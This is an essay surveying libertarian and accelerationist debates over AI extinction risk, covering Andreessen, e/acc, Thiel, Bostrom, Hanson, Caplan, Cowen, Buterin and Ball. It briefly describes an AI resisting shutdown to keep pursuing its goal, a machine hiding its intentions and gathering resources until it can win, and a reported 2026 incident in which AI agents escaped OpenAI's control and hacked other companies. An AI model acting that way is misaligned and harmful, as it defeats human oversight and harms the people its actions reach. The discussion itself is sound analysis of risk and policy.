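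Andreessen was right that a machine need not inherit an animal's fear of death or desire to dominate, and people who imagine a resentful robot do make that mistake. But Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on machines having such drives. By about 2002 he was describing a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcome scores highest, with no reference to life or feelings. A chess program isn't alive and perhaps wants nothing, but it still takes its opponent's queen. A machine that pursued a goal in the wider world might avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow investor accepted every benefit on Andreessen's list but rejected his claim that AI doesn't have goals.

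Jacobs noticed that Andreessen's description of AI kept changing. Andreessen called it an "infinitely compassionate" tutor and adviser in the hopeful passages, but only code in the passages on danger. He could reply that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, whatever happens inside it. But people who fear AI can say in the same way that its "goals" describe how it behaves.

Andreessen also asked what observation could prove the fear wrong, and complained that believers could only answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!" The demand is fair, but it also applies to his own claim that people control AI as they control any other technology. In 2026 OpenAI temporarily lost control of AI agents running inside the company, and they hacked other companies. This is evidence against Andreessen's claim, although it does not show that AI will cause human extinction.

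Andreessen was right that people have panicked over electric light, cars, radio and the internet, and that the benefits of each turned out to be much larger than the harm. His manifesto also argued that caution had held back a useful technology. Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power stations by 2000, and Andreessen blamed the failure to build them on the precautionary principle, the rule that developers should show a technology to be safe before using it. Nuclear power is his best example, because people who were afraid of it kept burning coal, and coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does.

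For most new technologies, this record is a good reason to ignore predictions of doom. It is less useful for AI because it contains only disasters that people survived. Even if some invention could kill everyone, the record would look the same until it did. The lesson from ordinary technologies is that people should build things, see what goes wrong and fix it. That lesson applies to AI only if developers would get the chance to fix their mistakes, and the number of past panics is not evidence that they would.

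Andreessen has continued to make the optimistic case in 2026. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive and described it as an aid to human thinking more than a replacement for people (Andreessen and Rogan (2026), in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). A June conversation published by his firm, a16z, covered much the same ground. By then the president Andreessen had backed was restricting AI companies, as Masnick and Bode pointed out on the blog Techdirt.

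More recently, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen argues that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world consists of 8 billion people with messy lives and institutions. If he is right, people will have more time to notice mistakes, but hospitals and drug companies will also be slow to use AI. A pause in developing new models would therefore cause fewer deaths than the word "murder" suggests.

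### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Andreessen had been talking to the accelerationists before either of his essays appeared. On 3 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the pause letter, he joined Guillaume Verdon and a pseudonymous writer called bayeslord in a live conversation on Twitter. In a transcript from diyhpl.us (2023), Verdon, still using the pseudonym Beff Jezos, recalls wondering whether anything could have a point if the universe will probably run down, and says physics led him out of this "nihilistic rabbit hole". He met bayeslord and a few others in similar conversations about the meaning of life, and they bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

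The New Atlantis reports that when Verdon announced the movement in May 2022, some readers asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword". Verdon and bayeslord explained the movement that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which derives a view of capitalism and AI from physics.

The derivation starts with entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. Physicists can calculate how much more likely a process is than its exact reverse. In the simplest case, the relation is

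P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^S

where S is the entropy the process produces, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For an egg falling on the floor, S is so enormous that nobody ever sees one put itself back together. The physicist Jeremy England used relations of this kind to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy may, in some conditions, drift into arrangements that absorb the energy well and release it as heat, since such changes are hard to undo. He called this dissipative adaptation.

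Verdon and bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it when they multiply. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Verdon and bayeslord saw companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that moves resources to the organisms most useful to civilisation. On this view, AI is the next step in a process that began with the first cells.

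The argument against regulation uses the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness within it. Suppose half of an economy grows at 1% a year and the other half at 5%. The average growth rate is 3%, and the variance is 0.02² = 0.0004. As the faster half becomes a larger share of the economy, the average growth rate at first rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. If a regulator made both halves grow at 3%, the variance would be zero and the average would stay at 3%.

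Verdon and bayeslord added that officials rely on simple models of a chaotic system, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that a central authority fails completely if its leaders become corrupt. These are mostly Hayek's points in engineering terms. They also liked the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea of "network states", communities that would organise online and compete for members. Bell had similarly proposed that legal systems compete for customers.

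### Why critics reject the step from physics to ethics

Some of the physics supports the argument less than it seems to. The relation above compares a process with its own reverse. It does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, and England's suggestion holds only in particular conditions. A forest fire releases the energy in wood much faster than the forest's animals do, so a tendency towards entropy alone would not particularly favour intelligence. In *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord first describe matter that turns free energy into entropy, and later a civilisation that turns it into "utility", which is something different. Fisher's theorem has a similar limit, because fitness there means success at multiplying, which a company can achieve by cheating its customers.

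Most critics have focused on the next step, where Verdon and bayeslord want people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process they have described. Even if the universe favours some outcome, that does not show the outcome is good. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. In a comment under the *Notes*, one reader imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills her death, and instead explains to her how the nitrogen in her body will help other living things grow.

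Some accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is pointless because it will win. That may be a reason for people to resign themselves to acceleration, but it isn't a reason to help. If acceleration is inevitable, it needs no movement, and if people can slow it, the outcome isn't settled. A worldwide ban on AI would also be a product of the laws of physics, so if states adopted one, it could equally be called the will of the universe.

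Accelerationists could repair the argument by adding a judgement about value, such as that conscious intelligence is good and more of it is better, which many of their opponents would accept. They would then need the physics only to show that competition produces more intelligence, and the two sides would still disagree about whether a race to build AI would lead to minds worth having.

Another possible repair is to appeal to prudence by arguing that anyone who slows down will lose to competitors who don't. This is often true, and it makes it hard for one country to stop alone. But by the same reasoning, if AI systems become better than humans at finding and using energy, competition should favour the AI systems, and humans will lose, including those who make this argument.

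### Nick Land and the question of successors

Verdon and bayeslord accepted that consequence, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They likened a preference for human minds to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth, and argued that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been able to stop its successors from evolving. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must move into machines to spread to the stars.

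In a footnote they trace the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capital and technology as one system that was escaping human control and using people to build itself. He did not think people would remain part of it, and wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

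Andreessen took the name "techno-capital machine" from Land but gave it nearly the opposite meaning. He wrote in his manifesto that the machine "serves us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He listed Land, Verdon and bayeslord among his patron saints, although anyone who accepts Land's account of the machine has little reason to believe Andreessen's.

The *Notes* contain one reassurance for people who would mind being replaced by something with no inner life. Verdon and bayeslord thought there was no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage over them. They offered no evidence that consciousness helps anything capture energy. Yudkowsky had relied on a similar hope until about 2002, but he expected reason to bring about a good outcome, while Verdon and bayeslord relied on evolution and markets.

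An accelerationist can welcome artificial successors without wanting AI to kill people, and may hope that humans will live alongside them or gradually join them. Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably gave little thought to thermodynamics. They liked new technology, considered a rogue AI very unlikely, and opposed a ban on AI as they would a ban on penicillin. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described "radical libertarian" wrote that the movement was really about everything he and others used to discuss on the Extropian mailing lists, from biotechnology to settling space. That describes its mood well, but More's Extropians wanted people to live as long as they liked and to merge with their machines, while Verdon and bayeslord criticised the focus on enhancing humans as too human-centred.

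In April 2026, on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, who wants to speed up defensive technologies first. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* still describes e/acc as the view that people should push AI forward as quickly as possible. But much of the debate concerned more ordinary political questions. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the two men discussed whether anyone can steer AI progress, how dangerous it is to concentrate power, and what open source would do for people who don't own the leading companies.

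### Thiel on stagnation

Peter Thiel does not share this excitement about AI. He has argued for years that technical progress outside computing has been disappointing since about 1970. People have better phones, but they travel no faster than their parents did and still die of the same diseases. He thinks this stagnation is dangerous as well as sad, because people in an economy that isn't growing can gain only at each other's expense, which leads to bitter politics and perhaps to war. AI seems to him the only technology now producing much growth, so he would accept a good deal of risk to keep it.

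Thiel told the Oxford Union in January 2023 that Yudkowsky's institute had gone from transhumanism to Luddism. He saw this as part of a wider change in which, he believed, scientists and intellectuals had begun to excuse the slowdown in technological progress by saying that progress was too dangerous anyway. If even people who had devoted their lives to building superintelligence now wanted to stop, he could expect little resistance to that view from anyone else.

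Thiel accepts that the dangers are real. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he discussed why the world had stopped building nuclear power stations. He put more weight on India's 1974 bomb test than on the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which most people blame. India had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, so other governments learned that they could not spread the power stations without spreading the weapons. On this account, governments had a serious reason for caution, but their caution still deprived the world of a source of cheap, clean energy. Andreessen blames a bad principle for killing nuclear power and leaves out the reason governments had for caution.

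In June 2025 Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI was more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and compared it with the internet in the late 1990s. He accepted that it carried risks but still wanted people to try it, because he saw stagnation as the alternative. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to change themselves radically, and complained that transhumanists were not ambitious enough because they would alter the body but not the soul.

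Much of Thiel's disagreement with Yudkowsky follows from that comparison with the internet. A worldwide ban would be a wild overreaction if AI matters about as much as the internet did, but if AI could kill everyone, a decade of slow growth would be well worth accepting to prevent that. Thiel's argument about stagnation is a reason to value what AI may produce, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

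### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's other argument would still matter if the danger were large. He thinks nobody could stop AI without creating something close to a world government, and that such a government would be worse than the risk. In Oxford he supported this with Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thought this was partly luck, and nobody can put a ball back. He asked readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to release nuclear energy using only glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of 8 billion people would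 contain 8,000 of them. He also described technologies that would cause a disaster even if their users meant well. An AI that its makers could not control would be one of these.

He blamed the danger on what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from secretly doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably cooperate on global problems, and people have many different motives, some of them destructive. He hypothesised that continued technical progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. He considered several ways out and thought the general remedies were much better policing, to catch people before they act, and effective global governance. To show what such policing might require, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which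 everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch anyone who behaves suspiciously.

Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true, and he warned that a government with such powers could become a lasting tyranny. Thiel treated the paper as an admission that concern about existential risk leads to such a government. He had a point, since Bostrom had concluded that ordinary states could not protect the world from every possible invention.

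Thiel could even call a world government an existential risk, since it might ruin humanity's prospects permanently without killing everyone. Nobody could flee it, as people can flee a bad national government, and it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its citizens a better way to live. If it also controlled research, it could prevent anyone from inventing the means to overthrow it.

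Bostrom would reply that refusing to govern a black-ball technology preserves nobody's liberty if the technology then kills everyone. Whether people should risk tyranny depends on how likely each disaster is and whether they could recover from it. Thiel usually compares world government with stagnation or ordinary political freedom, and less often with extinction, which is the comparison his opponents have in mind.

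AI also differs from a bomb that anyone could make at home, because governments can count the chips that the most advanced models need without making everyone wear a camera. MIRI's draft treaty would do this and still leave countries independent. But Thiel's worry will return if researchers learn to train the same model with fewer chips, because inspectors will then have to watch smaller computers and more people. MIRI's limit of sixteen chips already goes some way in that direction.

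### The Antichrist lectures

Since 2025 Thiel has expressed this argument in religious language. Between 16 September and 6 October 2025, he lectured four times on the Antichrist, off the record, at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club (Colsy, 2026, *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures*). Someone leaked recordings to the Washington Post. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world shortly before its end.

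Thiel argued that people in earlier centuries might have expected the Antichrist to be an evil scientist with terrible weapons, but that today he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" (quoted in Reason, 2025). In Thiel's account, he would talk constantly about the end of the world, promise peace and safety, and use people's fear to build a single world state. Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

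That misdescribes what Yudkowsky and Bostrom want. Yudkowsky asked for a ban on large AI training runs and would have liked to exempt biology. Bostrom thought giving up technology in general was neither possible nor desirable. Thiel could answer that he was describing where their proposals would lead, and *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he regards such people as unwitting helpers. A legionnaire in this sense may be sincere, like one of Andreessen's Baptists.

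In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published their second essay on the subject in the religious magazine First Things. They drew on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian and pacifist who wins the world's gratitude before he rules it. They warned that a dangerous concentration of power may look benign, and that people may ask for it. Libertarians have made the same point without theology. Reason's article mentions *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economist Robert Higgs argued that American governments took new powers in each emergency and never gave all of them back.

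Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir with Thiel, defends the religious version. His *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* argues that old models can help people think about new problems. When Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, one critic, Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the project to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*.

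Lichtenberg objects that the portrait of the Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's own companies and investments. Douthat had earlier suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. Thiel's interests don't prove him wrong, and he had held similar political views for decades. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that if every appeal to safety may be a step towards the Antichrist, nobody can propose a safety rule in good faith and have it judged on its details. A modest and popular rule would even look more suspicious than a clumsy one, because the Antichrist is supposed to be attractive.

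Thiel has become more specific in 2026. In closed talks in Paris early in the year, he described a choice between a "one-world state" aligned with the Antichrist and a catastrophe like Armageddon if that project fails (Fortune (2026)). He still believes in the second danger, but he thinks people already worry enough about nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and too little about the government that would promise to protect them. In Nashville, by October, he was accusing Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting the unpopularity of AI, and he called regulation a step towards "one world government" (Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). Some politicians surely do exploit that fear, but a national licensing requirement is very different from a world state, and Thiel's case is much stronger against a worldwide ban than against a national law.

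Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, made the political point without any theology on a panel in November 2026. When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced models, Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). That would be true if AI became as easy to build as Bostrom's imaginary bomb, but it isn't true while the strongest models still need large data centres.

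## Libertarian positions outside the two camps

Many libertarians sided with neither Yudkowsky nor Andreessen. Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, economists at George Mason University, all opposed stopping AI, but none relied on Andreessen's claim that a machine cannot have goals. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder and MIRI donor, thought AI might kill everyone but also feared any single authority strong enough to control it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, opposed nearly all AI regulation but came to support some rules to prevent catastrophes.

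| | On the case for a ban | On the case for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Accepts that an AI takeover is possible; thinks a sudden one very unlikely | Accepts that competition and law will mostly control AI; denies that AI must remain a tool |
| Caplan | Accepts that a machine could kill people without hating them; denies that one will quickly become able to | Accepts that governments are the likelier danger; doubted that AI would advance quickly |
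| Cowen | Accepts that alignment research is worthwhile; denies that anyone can foresee extinction | Accepts that America should press ahead; would give government some control |
| Buterin | Accepts that AI may kill everyone; rejects a permanent central authority | Accepts that most technology does great good; denies that all of it deserves equal speed |
| Ball | Accepts that companies will not prevent catastrophes unaided; rejects pauses and bans | Accepts that most AI rules do harm; thinks it foolish to deny the catastrophic risks |

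### Could one AI outgrow the world?

For several weeks in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI could suddenly become more powerful than everyone else put together. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and then to use those tools to build better ones still. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of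 small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had left the most important part, the human brain, unchanged. Natural selection and human brains had done all the designing in history, and neither could do much to redesign itself. Scientists build on each other's discoveries, but they have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its ability to design as well as its designs.

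A simple equation shows where the two men differed. Let x be an AI's ability, and suppose it grows at the rate

dx/dt = k × x^a

where k is a constant and a measures how much greater ability speeds up further improvement. If a is 1, the AI's ability doubles at regular intervals, as an economy does. If a is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and on paper ability becomes infinite in under three and a half years. If a is 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall early or to take off. Hanson thought a takeoff would require an extraordinarily strong feedback loop, because discoveries get harder and dozens of other things have to improve too.

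Yudkowsky's main evidence was evolution. Natural selection had acted on humanity's ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and their brains had kept improving without needing exponentially more time for each step. He added that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could far surpass it just by correcting them. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

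Hanson also estimated that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from being unimportant to ruling the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky thought the early stages would take years, and said even a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

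Hanson's other evidence came from economic history. Growth became much faster with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, but the pioneers' advantage shrank each time. The first humans displaced their rivals. The first farmers took over perhaps half the territory, while their neighbours copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh was early to industrialise but never ruled the world, because it needed other places to trade with and they could copy it. Yudkowsky thought a new kind of mind would take everything, as the first humans had.

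Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether anyone had the right to try to put a Friendly AI in charge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Hanson answered that many people would still see the attempt as "an act of war against them".

Yet Hanson never called the danger imaginary. At a public debate in 2011, he said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on the problem. After debating Hanson himself, Shapira (2024) put Hanson's probability of doom below 1% and his own at about 50% in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*.

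Events since 2008 have supported parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. The strongest models come from large companies with competitors close behind, whereas Yudkowsky had pictured a small team in a basement. Those models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while he had expected a well-designed mind to need little data. But one general design handles language, code and mathematics, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of many small, separate advances. Neither forecast can be properly tested until AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

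### Hanson on fear of descendants

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson also blamed part of the fear of AI on "othering", the old habit of uniting against a group because it seems dangerously different. He thought people usually do better by trading with such a group than by trying to control or destroy it.

He expected many organisations to supply many AIs under ordinary law. Customers would constantly see how the products behaved, and they and the makers would suffer most of the harm from mistakes, so both would look for misbehaviour. He thought the worst failures would resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. Where outsiders might suffer more of the harm, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance, an idea he soon developed into foom liability.

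Hanson argued that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and only partly out of kindness. Working adults could kill retirees and take their savings, but he thought they refrain partly because the first such robbery might make it easier for others to rob them next. He expected similar incentives to restrain AIs, and warned against enslaving any that might resent it.

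The argument from incentives is a good answer to the idea that only human kindness keeps the peace. But the incentives work only on those who can be punished, and Hanson accepted that any coalition might try to rob others if it believed it was strong enough. Adults who killed retirees would also have to worry about being killed in their own old age, a worry an AI would not have.

Hanson was less optimistic than Andreessen about jobs. He thought a sudden change to an AI economy was likely enough to plan for, and that most people might then starve unless they received enough charity. He suggested "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out to people left without wages by giving them part of a worldwide portfolio of assets that gain from AI, such as hardware, energy, patents and land.

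Hanson also accepted that AIs might gradually and lawfully become richer than humans, until people no longer ran civilisation. He regards AIs as a kind of descendant, and descendants have always changed what their ancestors valued. The LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing fear of AI with fear of immigrants and of a younger generation free to change traditions. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He summarised their first step as claiming that little can be predicted from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances. He thought this argument would condemn almost any change, because the same is true of children who grow up in a changed world.

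The comparison of AIs to children works against people who want human values never to change. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who in the 1990s was happy for machines to succeed humanity but changed his mind because he thought they might want nothing of value. It is also weaker against the fear that AIs will kill people, because most parents can accept children with strange opinions more easily than children who would kill them.

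Hanson thinks most work on AI risk should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said people should usually wait until a problem appears in substantial form before trying to solve it, because resources saved now will grow. He allowed for exceptions, and Yudkowsky argues that AI is one.

### Caplan's answer, premise by premise

Bryan Caplan had challenged people who had a favourite catastrophe to explain why they found it so much more convincing than the others. In March 2016 Yudkowsky replied with three premises and a conclusion, and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan responded to each one.

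1. An intelligent machine can pursue almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed that they are not automatically nice, and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.
2. A machine need not hate people to hurt them. One that only wanted to make paperclips could use human atoms, and would have reason to gain resources and hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Caplan wrote, "Agree."
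3. AIs may gain ability very rapidly, or end up far more capable than people. Caplan disagreed "at least in spirit". He thought Hanson had won the 2008 debate, and said he would be grateful for self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. Caplan disagreed, because no species is automatically nice, including humans. He thought the argument needed a stronger first premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice.

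Caplan thought that stronger premise was plausible, but only because governments would build nasty AIs on purpose. He found this no more frightening than the nasty governments that already exist. A larger role for AI made him slightly less worried, because human error and passion had nearly caused nuclear war.

A reader called John pointed out that if Caplan accepted the second premise, a dangerous AI could arise by accident, without a malevolent government. Caplan's whole defence therefore rests on the third premise. A paperclip machine about as clever as a person would be a problem the police could handle.

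On Econlib, Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. He wrote that people can imagine someone clever enough to make himself cleverer, but that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of argument was that people who see an asteroid approaching should not expect centuries of rising living standards to change its course. That answer holds if the danger is real, but Caplan was questioning whether anyone had observed such a danger.

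Caplan's forecast of slow progress now looks less plausible. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before his ten years were up. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his economics exams, graded it a D, and bet that AI would not be regularly earning As on them by 2029, but GPT-4 got an A that March. This doesn't prove that AI will far surpass humans, but it weakens the case for his confidence about the third premise.

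### The end-of-the-world bet

In January 2017 Caplan bet Yudkowsky that unaligned AI would not end the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky joked that because Caplan was so good at winning bets, this one might help to save the world. Under the terms, Caplan would pay Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans were still living on the surface of the Earth at the start of 2030.

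Caplan paid first, so Yudkowsky can spend the money before the doom he is betting on. To Caplan, who thought the danger negligible, the bet was a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to come out ahead if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 50%. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, that threshold falls to about 35%.

As of December 2026, the bet has just over three years to run. A $100 bet is weak evidence of what anyone believes, and a Caplan win would not refute Yudkowsky, who has always refused to give a date. In 2016 he said only that he seemed to be planning for somewhere between 8 and 40 years.

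### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen thought it was a mistake to argue over premises. He published an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023, and the Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argued that nobody could have predicted what the printing press would do. It made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He expected AI to be just as unpredictable and recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including extinction, as unlikely. He especially distrusted long chains of reasoning about doom, because destruction is easy to describe but nobody can describe in advance how a changed society will hold together. He thought this made people gloomier the longer they argued.

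Cowen expected someone to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option. Most living Americans had known only slow technical change and American dominance. He thought the period of slow change was ending and that American dominance might be ending too. If upheaval was coming anyway, he argued, people should at least get something for it. He did not believe countries would cooperate on AI, and he preferred American AI to Chinese AI. "We should take the plunge," he concluded. He still favoured research on alignment, and had funded some of it.

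Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described the fallacy as reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, he argued, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit would not show that the chance of an attack was only 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely.

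Past cases don't settle the odds either. Cowen's supporters could say that humanity has made about a hundred major inventions and survived them all. Alexander countered that more intelligent human species had replaced their predecessors about a dozen times and wiped them out each time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second near 100%, so choosing between them requires further argument. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number.

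Alexander is right that ignorance can't make a risk small, but his own rule of assigning 50% under total uncertainty has a similar fault. A person who knows nothing about a starship could assign 50% each to "it will attack", "it will trade" and "it is empty", for a total of 150%. Alexander also passed over the stronger half of Cowen's essay, which is that the size of the risk matters much less to the decision if stopping is impossible. But that argument relies on predictions about China, diplomacy and American power, which Cowen made with a confidence he would not allow people who worried about extinction.

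Cowen has since accepted a role for the state. In Marginal Revolution (2026), he writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than any government, but that a government with no say will "lunge and take over the whole thing". He wants "perpetual interference" that does some good for safety and gives officials a sense of control, but not too much. He still opposes slowing AI down. The Free Press lists his column from the same month, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, with the warning that America's enemies won't slow their own AI.

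### Buterin and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin's November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed an alternative to e/acc that he called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Like Andreessen, he thought technology had done immense good and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. But he thought people had to choose which technologies to speed up, because the pursuit of profit would not automatically produce the right ones.

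Buterin wanted to favour technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He thought these also protect freedom. Where attack is easy, people need a strong ruler to defend them, or fall under one who conquers them. Where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, small communities can govern themselves. He had several kinds of defence in mind:

- against disease: better air filters, vaccines, and tests of waste water that detect an outbreak early
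- against war and disaster: local sources of energy and communication that keep working when central systems fail
- against hacking: secure hardware, and software that mathematicians can prove free of certain faults
- against deception: prediction markets, and systems like Twitter's Community Notes that let users with different views correct false claims

Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2001 under the name "selective support", but he wanted to speed up Friendly AI first. Buterin agreed with Yudkowsky's later view that superintelligence might kill everyone, but disagreed with him about putting one body in charge of it. Buterin ran nine Twitter polls asking people to choose between a ten-year delay of advanced AI and a monopoly held by some company, government or international organisation. In each poll, most voters chose the delay.

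Better air filters would help against an engineered virus, whether a terrorist or an AI released it, but they would do little against a superintelligence that could invent an attack nobody had prepared for. Buterin recognised this and suggested that people would eventually have to merge with their machines, starting with brain-computer interfaces, so that humans stayed part of the decision-making. That would take a long time, and superintelligence may arrive first.

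In January 2025 he addressed that problem in *d/acc: one year later*. If superintelligence might be only a few years away, he would start with liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that does harm. If he became convinced liability was too weak, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Large AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not stop one company and let another continue.

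The last detail makes the plan attractive to a libertarian, because officials can misuse a power to grant exceptions much more easily than a power to stop everyone. The pause would also be temporary, unlike MIRI's ban, and would not affect small computers. But governments would still have to agree to it, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody builds chips without the component. The three signers could also switch off the world's data centres, which is the kind of central power Buterin set out to avoid, even if they could use it in only one way.

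### Ball and the approach of Leviathan

Dean Ball is much closer to Andreessen. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He rejects pauses, bans, taxes to protect jobs, and rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation. He wants to abolish whole areas of existing law so that companies can build robots and self-driving cars.

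He makes one exception, for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. The first of his four reasons is that mass death is very bad. The second is that defending the nation is a basic purpose of the state, even to someone who considers it a "tragic necessity".

The third is economic. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company's owners could lose at most the value of the company, which Ball puts at $800 billion, or 16% of the victims' losses. Damage of $1 trillion would already ruin them, so they gain little from preventing anything worse if prevention is expensive. More's preferred remedy, liability in the courts, therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

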